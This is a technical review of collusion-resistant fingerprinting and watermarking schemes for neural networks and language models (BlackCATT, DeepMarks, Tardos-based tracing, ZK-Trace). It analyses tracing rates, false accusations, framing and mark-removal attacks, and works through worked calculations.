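*BlackCATT* lowers this rate by simulating collusion during training. When the server marks a copy, it also averages that copy with each of five others. It compares each averaged model's answers with both participants' labels and penalises only the smaller of the two errors, so the model may match either participant. The server also slightly alters the trigger images so that smaller differences between copies are enough to produce different labels.

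With ordinary training, the violation rate stayed high to the end. The server could still identify someone who leaked a copy alone, but not colluders. Tracing was also less efficient with the adjusted triggers but without the simulated collusion. The full method worked nearly as well when colluders combined random layers from different copies, although the simulations had covered only averages of two copies.

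### Violation rates in earlier work

The method developed from experiments on a much smaller network. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) trained 100 copies of a four-layer classifier for handwritten digits, each with 1,000 triggers. When the recipients shared triggers, finding one leaker among 100 took about 18 queries on average, compared with about 600 when each recipient had separate triggers.

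They measured these violation rates:

| What happened to the model | One recipient alone | Average of two copies | Average of six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Pruning 80% of the weights in its convolutional layers | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Merging alone caused few violations, but fine-tuning or pruning the merged model caused many more. The developer could still identify a colluder by using more triggers. All the copies started from the same initial weights, and tracing no longer worked when the researchers used different starting weights.

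Federated learning made the problem harder. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found in 2024 that tracing failed until they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the trigger answers don't depend on a few weak ones. A copy could answer every trigger correctly and still lose its marks when averaged with another, so high accuracy on the triggers had not been a reliable sign of protection. Their later paper, *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, made tracing more efficient by scaling down less important weights before marking. It tested coalitions of up to ten, but still on handwritten digits. According to *BlackCATT*, neither dropout nor this scaling had a significant effect on the larger networks.

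### How often colluders escape

The next table gives the share of coalitions from which the server identified nobody in *BlackCATT*, which tested 100 random coalitions of each size. ResNet18 is another standard image network, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The server used the final version of the triggers throughout.

| Round after which the copies leaked | VGG16, CIFAR-10: two colluders | VGG16, CIFAR-10: five colluders | ResNet18, CIFAR-100: two colluders | ResNet18, CIFAR-100: five colluders |
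|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 500 | 20% | 94% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

After the last round, the server identified a member of every two-member coalition. It missed more than half of the five-member coalitions when there were ten classes, but none when there were a hundred.

The number of classes may explain much of this difference, although the two experiments also used different networks. A match earns more points when there are more labels to choose from. Suppose a merged model always gives the label of one colluder, chosen at random for each trigger. If we ignore a small cutoff that *BlackCATT* applies to the label probabilities, each of five colluders averages about 116 points with ten classes, below the threshold of 141, and about 396 with a hundred classes, above the threshold of 313. These averages are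 this report's own calculation from the scoring rule.

Colluders lose little accuracy by leaking early. After round 250, VGG16 classified 86.5% of the photographs correctly, about one percentage point less than at the end. The server can catch more early leaks by keeping old versions of the triggers. For VGG16 copies from round 500, using the triggers from that round reduced the share of pairs missed from 20% to zero.

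Colluders who also pruned the merged model and fine-tuned it on their own data were harder to trace. The server still usually identified one colluder in groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100.

*BlackCATT* was not tested against colluders who run their copies side by side, and two of them could be enough to defeat it. Two participants hold the same label for about a quarter of the triggers with ten classes, and for about 3% with a hundred. If, whenever their copies disagree, they return a label that neither holds, each scores at most about 97 points on average with ten classes and 39 with a hundred, both below the thresholds. This calculation also ignores the cutoff. The service would give wrong answers to ordinary questions on which the copies disagree, but colluders who can recognise noise images could do this only on likely triggers.

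### Why violations rarely harm innocent recipients

In all these cases, the culprits probably escape. When a merged model gives a label that no colluder holds, every colluder loses points. As long as innocent participants' labels are independent of the model's answers, their gains and losses still balance on average, so Tardos's false-accusation bound holds however many violations occur. *BlackCATT* may weaken this independence, because the server adjusts the trigger images using everyone's labels. A trigger could come to resemble the class that certain participants hold, and a classifier might then give that label even if its marks were gone.

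One setting, which made all labels almost equally likely, had worked best in the handwritten-digit experiments. In *BlackCATT*, however, it sometimes led the server to accuse particular innocent participants, mainly when colluders had heavily pruned and retrained a merged VGG16 model. The retrained model had lost most of its marks and regained its usual biases towards certain classes. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore used more uneven label probabilities.

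They saw no false accusations with those probabilities and a limit of one in a million. A few hundred coalitions are too few to confirm such a small probability, so they also raised the limit to 10% per participant. The server then accused an innocent participant in at most 4.2% of the tests with five colluders, and in none with one or two. It also linked 8.4% of 250 unrelated, unmarked models to one of 60 participants.

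The bound applies to one check of one participant. A server that checks twenty participants after each of 250 triggers makes 5,000 checks. If the bound is one in a million per check, the server's chance of making at least one false accusation could be as high as 0.5%.

### Trigger marks in language models

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, designed trigger marks for copies running side by side. Their triggers are the openings of ordinary English sentences, and the trained answer is a plausible but unlikely next word. For example, a sentence about the vital role proteins play might continue with "as" instead of the usual "in". Each trigger-answer pair, which they call a fingerprint, is one binary mark. A copy has a 1 if the developer trained it to give the unusual answer, and a 0 otherwise.

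Triggers with ordinary wording are hard to filter out, and unusual but sensible answers harm the model less than random ones. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 marks of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, without significantly lowering its benchmark scores.

If only one recipient held each mark, colluders could suppress all their marks, because one copy would give an odd answer while the others agreed on a normal one. The developer therefore gives each mark to each recipient at random with probability p, so that any small coalition will share some marks. After a leak, the developer tries all the triggers on the suspect model. Each time it gives a trained answer, everyone who holds that mark gets one point. The developer names the recipient with the most points.

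The proof that this works relies on what Nasery and colleagues call the unanimous-response assumption, that if all the coalition's copies give the same answer, the coalition must return it. With M marks and c colluders, an average of Mpᶜ marks are in every colluder's copy, and each colluder gets a point for each of them. The colluders may also reveal some other marks to raise innocent recipients' scores. They add the least to their own highest score if they choose marks that only one of them holds and take equal numbers from each member.

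With p = 1/(2c), the chance that a particular innocent recipient scores at least as high as the top colluder is no more than

e^(−F/(2c)),

where F is the number of marks that all the colluders hold. For N recipients and a permitted failure probability δ, the proof then gives a sufficient number of marks:

M = 4c · (2c)ᶜ · ln(2N/δ).

For 2,048 recipients and δ = 1%, this comes to about 1,650 marks for pairs, 33,500 for coalitions of three and 847,000 for coalitions of four. For coalitions of four, each copy would have to hold about 106,000 marks, over four times as many as Nasery and colleagues put into Llama-3.1-8B. They expect large coalitions to be rare because running many copies is expensive. That is a good reason if the coalition runs its copies side by side, but a merged model costs no more to run than a single copy.

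The merging tests combined a marked copy only with unmarked models. When the copy was averaged equally with the base model, 74% of its 1,024 marks survived. With a version of the model trained to follow instructions, 61% survived. A merged model may therefore often show marks that only one of two colluders held.

### Three colluders among 2,048 recipients

In practice the scheme needs far fewer marks than the proof requires. Nasery and colleagues tested coalitions of three among 2,048 recipients, with p = 0.243. With more than about 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy, the developer almost always identified a colluder. This held for all four coalition strategies they tested: returning the majority answer, returning the minority answer, refusing whenever the copies disagreed, and a strategy chosen to make tracing as hard as possible.

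The next table shows why. It lists expected scores with 2,048 marks, calculated for this report, not measured. The calculation assumes that copies without a mark all give the same ordinary answer. The last column estimates the highest score among the 2,045 innocent recipients.

| What the colluders do when their copies disagree | Each colluder | Average innocent recipient | Highest innocent recipient |
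|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 29 | 7 | 16 |
| Return the majority answer | 213 | 74 | 100 |
| Return the minority answer | 315 | 215 | 259 |
| Reveal about 190 extra marks, each held by one colluder | 92 | 53 | 75 |

If they refuse, only the marks that all three hold remain, about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). An innocent recipient holds about 7 of these. The fourth strategy is the hardest to trace by the proof's measure, but the colluders still score clearly higher than everyone else.

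Fine-tuning narrows the gap between colluders and innocent recipients. In a separate test with 1,024 marks, 77% survived fine-tuning on examples of instructions and replies. If three colluders fine-tuned their copies separately and each lost 23% of the marks at random, they would share only about 13 of the original 29, while the innocent recipient with the most marks would have about 9. Nasery and colleagues leave attacks that combine fine-tuning with collusion to future work.

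The rule that names the top scorer has no threshold, so the developer may name an innocent recipient if most of the shared marks are lost. A threshold based on the number of trained answers would make this unlikely. For example, if the suspect model gives 29 trained answers, the developer could require at least 21 points. The chance that any of the 2,045 innocent recipients reaches that score is about 1 in 7,500, provided that the coalition doesn't know who holds which marks.

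### When colluders know the victim's marks

The list of who holds which marks must stay secret, just as a Tardos codebook must. Suppose three colluders know which marks an innocent recipient holds and want to frame that recipient. They must give the trained answer for any mark that all three of them hold. For every other mark, they give the trained answer if the victim and at least one colluder hold it, and the ordinary answer if not.

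The victim then scores

2,048 × 0.243 × (1 − 0.757³) ≈ 282 points.

Each colluder scores about 143 points, with about 121 from marks shared with the victim and 22 from marks that all three colluders hold but the victim does not. The developer would name the victim, who has nearly twice as many points as any colluder. These figures are also this report's calculation.

When the developer tests their copies, colluders can record the triggers and see how those copies respond. This does not reveal other recipients' marks, because the developer assigned them independently. The danger is a leaked or published codebook, which would reveal those marks.

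The 22 marks that the victim lacks show that the leaked model is not simply the victim's copy. They do not rule out the victim's involvement, because the victim and any one of the colluders could have produced exactly the same answers. No two colluders could have done so without the third, because the model also shows marks that only the third colluder and the victim hold. A developer who looks for the smallest coalition that explains the answers will therefore find three pairs, each including the victim.

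## False accusations measured in tests of weight-fingerprinting schemes

Researchers can measure framing by marking a set of copies, merging some of them and counting how often the tracing rule identifies an innocent recipient. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) reported such tests for marks in weights, with no false accusations within their system's design limit. They described the system as the first fingerprinting scheme for neural networks. In 2026 another team rebuilt a scheme of this type for comparison, and it accused innocent recipients for half of the coalitions tested, most likely because the team could not read the marks without errors.

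### Codewords from a block design

A block design groups points into blocks so that any two points appear together in exactly one block. In *DeepMarks*, each point is a mark and each recipient has one block. The recipient's codeword has 0s at the points in that block and 1s everywhere else. With v marks and k points in each block, the code serves v(v − 1)/(k(k − 1)) recipients and should identify up to k − 1 colluders. Chen and colleagues took this kind of code from research on images, including *Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting for Multimedia*.

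The marks are linear carriers like those described earlier. The developer averages one layer's weights over its output channels and multiplies the result by a secret random matrix. Fine-tuning then writes the recipient's codeword into this product. If m of K colluders hold a 1 at a mark, averaging their copies gives that mark a strength of

(2m − K)/K.

As in the detector of Trappe and colleagues, the developer reads a 1 only when a mark is near full strength, here above 0.85. With up to 13 colluders, this happens only where all of them have a 1, so the extracted word is the bitwise AND of their codewords. Each 1 in that word clears every recipient who has a 0 at the same mark.

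### Seven recipients on the Fano plane

The smallest useful block design is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each. Any two lines meet at exactly one point.

| Recipient | Points on the line | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
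| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with recipients 6 and 7 as the colluders. The AND of the two codewords is 1100000, with a 0 at every point on either line. Each of the other five recipients has a 0 at mark 1 or mark 2, so the 1s at those marks clear them and leave only the two colluders.

Suppose, in an example not taken from *DeepMarks*, that merging acts like a bitwise OR, so the leaked copy has a 1 wherever either colluder has one. This would happen if the developer set the threshold close to −1 instead of 1, or if the colluders wrote a 1 at every mark where their copies differ, which the marking assumption allows. The extracted word is then 1110111. Its only 0 is at mark 4, where the two colluders' lines meet.

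The line of recipient 1, who is innocent, also passes through that point. A developer who looks for recipients with a 0 at mark 4 finds recipients 1, 6 and 7 but cannot tell which of them colluded, because each of their codewords differs from the extracted word at two marks, and any two of the codewords combined by OR produce that word. The extracted word is also the majority word of the three codewords, the same three-way tie that Boneh and Shaw found in every binary code. A developer who applies the AND rule instead would clear everyone, including the colluders.

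Reading errors can also make innocent recipients look guilty, even when merging behaves like AND. If fine-tuning lowers the strength of mark 1 below the 0.85 threshold in the averaged copy of recipients 6 and 7, the developer reads 0100000. The developer can then use only mark 2 to clear recipients, so recipients 2 and 3 remain under suspicion along with the culprits. If every mark falls below the threshold, the developer reads all 0s and can't clear anyone.

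A coalition that exceeds the limit has a similar effect. When recipient 1 joins recipients 6 and 7, their three lines cover all seven points, so the AND is all 0s and everyone is a suspect. Cheng and Miao, in *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting*, use a coalition of this kind to criticise the method. Of the 35 possible groups of three in this code, seven leave all four innocent recipients under suspicion, and the other 28 leave one.

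Cheng and Miao suggest using OR as well as AND. In an exact average, the developer can see which marks all the colluders hold as 1, which they all hold as 0, and which differ among them. With a frameproof code, the developer can then use each outsider's separating mark to rule that outsider out, so Cheng and Miao conclude that developers can use these codes to trace culprits when colluders average their copies.

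*On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) goes further by using the exact values in the average. A value of 1/3, for example, shows that one colluder in three holds a 1. After identifying one colluder, the developer can subtract that person's share and examine what is left. The codes identify every colluder if the coalition is no larger than the design limit and the developer can read the averages accurately.

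### What the DeepMarks tests found

Chen and colleagues tested a code with 31 marks and 31 recipients, based on blocks of six points. The code should identify up to five colluders. They embedded it in two image classifiers and simulated 10,000 random coalitions of each size. For coalitions of up to five, they identified every colluder and accused nobody else. The limit stayed at five after they fine-tuned the merged models or pruned up to 99% of the weights.

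With more than five colluders, false accusations appeared and the share of culprits identified fell, levelling off at 19.35%. For large coalitions, the accusations were therefore no better than picking six of the 31 recipients at random, which would also catch 6/31 of the culprits on average.

The two classifiers gave almost the same results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to correct extraction of the codewords. If the developer reads every mark correctly, the outcome depends only on the code, which is mathematically guaranteed to work against five colluders. The experiments confirmed that the marks were readable under these conditions but did not measure how many innocent recipients the rule would accuse if some marks were wrong. In the 2019 conference version of *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rouhani and colleagues again tested only collusion by averaging and assumed that the codebook and secret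 matrices stay private.

The 2018 experiments also tested a simpler scheme that gives each of 30 recipients a private direction. A threshold of 0.3 correctly identified three colluders. With seven colluders, averaging weakened the signals so much that no threshold could catch all seven without also flagging recipient 30, who was innocent.

### Tardos codewords in a simulated federation

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, manuscript submitted September 2026) tests a scheme whose bound on false accusations allows for errors in reading the fingerprint. The scheme protects a classifier that monitoring stations use to recognise interference with satellite navigation. If a station leaked its copy, an attacker could use it to learn which jamming signals the classifier misses.

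The experiments used ten simulated stations, all with data from one recording campaign, and were repeated on the CIFAR-10 photographs. As in Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues' *BlackCATT*, each participant gets a secret random codeword from a Tardos code, but here the marks are inside the network. The server adds them only when it issues the final copies, so updates exchanged during shared training cannot carry one station's codeword into another's copy.

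Karim and colleagues tried two ways of storing the codewords. In the first, 512 marks are projections of the network's 4,800 batch-normalisation scales, and the code is designed for coalitions of two. In the second, the developer feeds the network 2,048 fixed inputs and reads one mark per input from its internal features, and the code is designed for coalitions of three. Either method lowers the marked copy's accuracy by roughly four to six percentage points.

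The main test covered the marks in the scales and allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming an innocent station in any one investigation. For each of 16 trained federations, Karim and colleagues examined all ten single copies and all 45 averages of two copies.

| Leaked model | Satellite-navigation data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single copies traced to their owner | 60 of 60 | 100 of 100 |
| Two-copy averages traced to a colluder | 270 of 270 | 442 of 450 |
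| Innocent stations named | 0 | 0 |

In total, the developer identified all 160 single leakers and at least one colluder in 712 of 720 pairs. The developer accused no one in the other eight cases.

These results did not depend on reading the marks accurately. In the averaged models, the developer misread 11% of the marks the two colluders shared on the satellite-navigation data, and 14% on CIFAR-10. Averaging probably did not cause the errors, since single copies in a related test had error rates of 12% and 15%. Such errors would be serious for a frameproof code. In the 208-mark code for a million recipients, a single separating bit can be all that protects a victim, and an 11% error rate gives the developer roughly a one in nine chance of misreading that bit.

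### A bound calculated for each leaked copy

The false-accusation bound in *ZK-Trace* uses the actual word that the developer extracts. The scores follow the symmetric Tardos rule. At a mark with bias p, write u₁ and u₀ for the terms that the rule gives a recipient who holds a 1 or a 0. For any positive number α, let

M = p · e^(αu₁) + (1 − p) · e^(αu₀).

With n marks and N recipients, the chance that any innocent recipient scores above a threshold z is then at most

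N · e^(−αz) · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ.

The developer looks for a value of α that makes this number small, allowing for rounding in the calculation. If the result is within the budget, Karim and colleagues call the accusation certified. A high score without a certificate counts only as a lead.

Calculating the bound separately for each word allows a much lower threshold. With ten recipients and 512 marks, the threshold in the main test is about 101 points, while the general formula, which covers every possible word in advance, would require about 210. Two colluders average only about 172 points each even if the developer reads every mark correctly, so most pairs would escape a 210-point threshold.

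All 880 certificates passed. The experiment was too small to confirm the 1 in 1,000 budget by counting, because a system that named innocent stations at exactly that rate would do so less than once in 880 investigations on average. The tests also reused the same copies in many pairs. Confidence in such a low rate therefore has to come from the theorem.

Like Tardos's original bound, the theorem requires an innocent recipient's symbols to be independent of the extracted word once the biases are fixed. Karim and colleagues explain that this holds when neither the leaked model nor the way the developer came to examine it reveals anything about the innocent recipient's codeword beyond the biases. A certificate cannot detect a failure of this condition, such as one caused by a leaked codebook, because the calculation assumes independence.

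A second theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, limits the chance that all the colluders escape. For coalitions of up to two, this chance is below 1% if 4% of the marks flip independently. The errors measured at shared marks were about three times as frequent, so the guarantee does not cover the networks in the main test, although the developer traced almost every pair.

### Larger coalitions

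Karim and colleagues also averaged more copies and accused every station whose score exceeded a threshold, without requiring a certificate. The table shows the share of coalitions for which they accused at least one colluder and no innocent station under this rule.

| Colluders among ten stations | Marks in scales, satellite data | Marks in scales, CIFAR-10 | Marks in features, satellite data | Marks in features, CIFAR-10 |
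|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% | 0% | 76% | 100% |

With five colluders, the marks in features still identified somebody every time. A stricter threshold of 97 points reduced the success rate for the marks in scales to 65% and 50% with three colluders, and to 10% and 5% with five.

This part of the study produced no false accusations, as expected of a Tardos code, which should protect innocent stations even when a coalition is larger than the code was designed for. But each figure comes from only 20 coalitions for marks in scales and 50 for marks in features, and coalitions of eight left only two innocent stations to accuse. A smaller set of tests with 40 stations, which left more innocent stations to accuse, also produced no false accusations.

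When Karim and colleagues simulated differences between the stations' receivers, tracing still succeeded in all 100 trials, but their ability to isolate a single leaker fell towards chance. They define isolating a leaker as naming the owner without accusing an innocent station, so the drop could mean that the rule accused innocent stations along with the owner. They do not report the number of such accusations for this test.

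### The DeepMarks-type comparison

In the same tests of larger coalitions, Karim and colleagues ran a block-design scheme modelled on *DeepMarks*. It accused at least one innocent station in 50% of all coalitions, and in 58% of those no larger than its design limit. The overall rate may be lower because the largest coalitions leave so few innocent stations to accuse.

They blame errors in reading the marks, which the AND rule does not allow for. In the Fano plane example, recipients 6 and 7 share only two 1s, and the developer needs both marks to clear everyone else. At an error rate of 11%, the developer would misread at least one of them in about 21% of cases and leave two or more innocent recipients under suspicion.

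The comparison shows that a block-design code's guarantee against accusing innocent recipients depends on reading the marks accurately. In the same tests, the Tardos scheme produced no false accusations even with many marks wrong. These results do not show that the original *DeepMarks* experiments were wrong, because they come from another team's reconstruction in a different setting. Chen and colleagues trained their own marks and read them without error.

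### How much the framing tests show

*ZK-Trace* also reports 400 trials of what it calls adaptive steering, none of which framed an innocent station. The simulation changed the extracted word so that more marks matched the majority of the colluders' own codewords. This reduced the share of marks at which the word disagreed with their codewords from 28% to 11%, which made the colluders easier to identify. The simulation was not designed to frame any particular station.

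The simulation also edited the bits after extraction instead of changing the model's weights. It therefore does not show whether colluders could produce a working model with the marks they want, or what would happen if they tried to frame a particular recipient.

The sample is small even for the attack it did simulate. If the true framing rate were r and the trials were independent, the chance of no framing in 400 trials would be (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. That chance stays above 5% until r reaches about 0.75%, so the result is compatible with a rate more than seven times the budget of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above the budget at the same 5% threshold would take about 3,000 independent trials without a false accusation.

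Another test, in *ZK-Trace*, did target a particular victim. Each station has a secret Tardos codeword and a public identity codeword, which is stored in the shared model. An attacker copied a victim's public codeword perfectly in all ten trials. A developer who relied on the public codeword would have blamed the victim every time, but one who relied on the secret codeword would never have done so. A station can also prove cryptographically that it holds the credential behind its public codeword. Karim and colleagues note that this proves only the station's identity, since an innocent recipient and a real leaker can both pass the check.

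The tests did not include an attacker who knows the victim's secret codeword. The directions that store the marks in the scales are public, so this attacker could work alone, adjusting a copy's scales until the developer reads the victim's codeword from it. Protection from framing therefore depends entirely on keeping the codewords secret.

### Removing the marks

Public directions also help recipients erase their own marks. In one attack, a station wrote the opposite of its codeword into the scales and random bits into the features. It escaped both tests in 5 of 20 runs. With twice as much training it escaped in all 20, but with four times as much it escaped in none, because its score became so negative that a separate test for tampering detected it. None of these runs led to an accusation against an innocent station.

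A leaker can also use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the leaked one. Distillation erased the marks in the scales in all 20 runs, and the new models were still about 80% accurate, compared with 93% for the original satellite-navigation model and 85% for the CIFAR-10 one. It also erased the marks of the other weight-based schemes in the comparison.

Whether the marks in features survived depended on what the new model imitated.

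| What the new model learned to copy | Runs in which the marks in features survived |
|---|---|
| Internal features, same network design | 20 of 20 |
| Internal features, larger network | 19 of 20 |
| Final outputs only | 0 of 20 |

A leaker who knows about these marks can therefore remove them by copying only the outputs. Karim and colleagues found no false accusations in the 180 distillation runs for which the tracing rule produced a verdict. In the one run where the larger network lost the marks, half of the bits differed from the owner's codeword. The owner's score of 55 points was too low for an accusation, so the leak was not traced to anyone.
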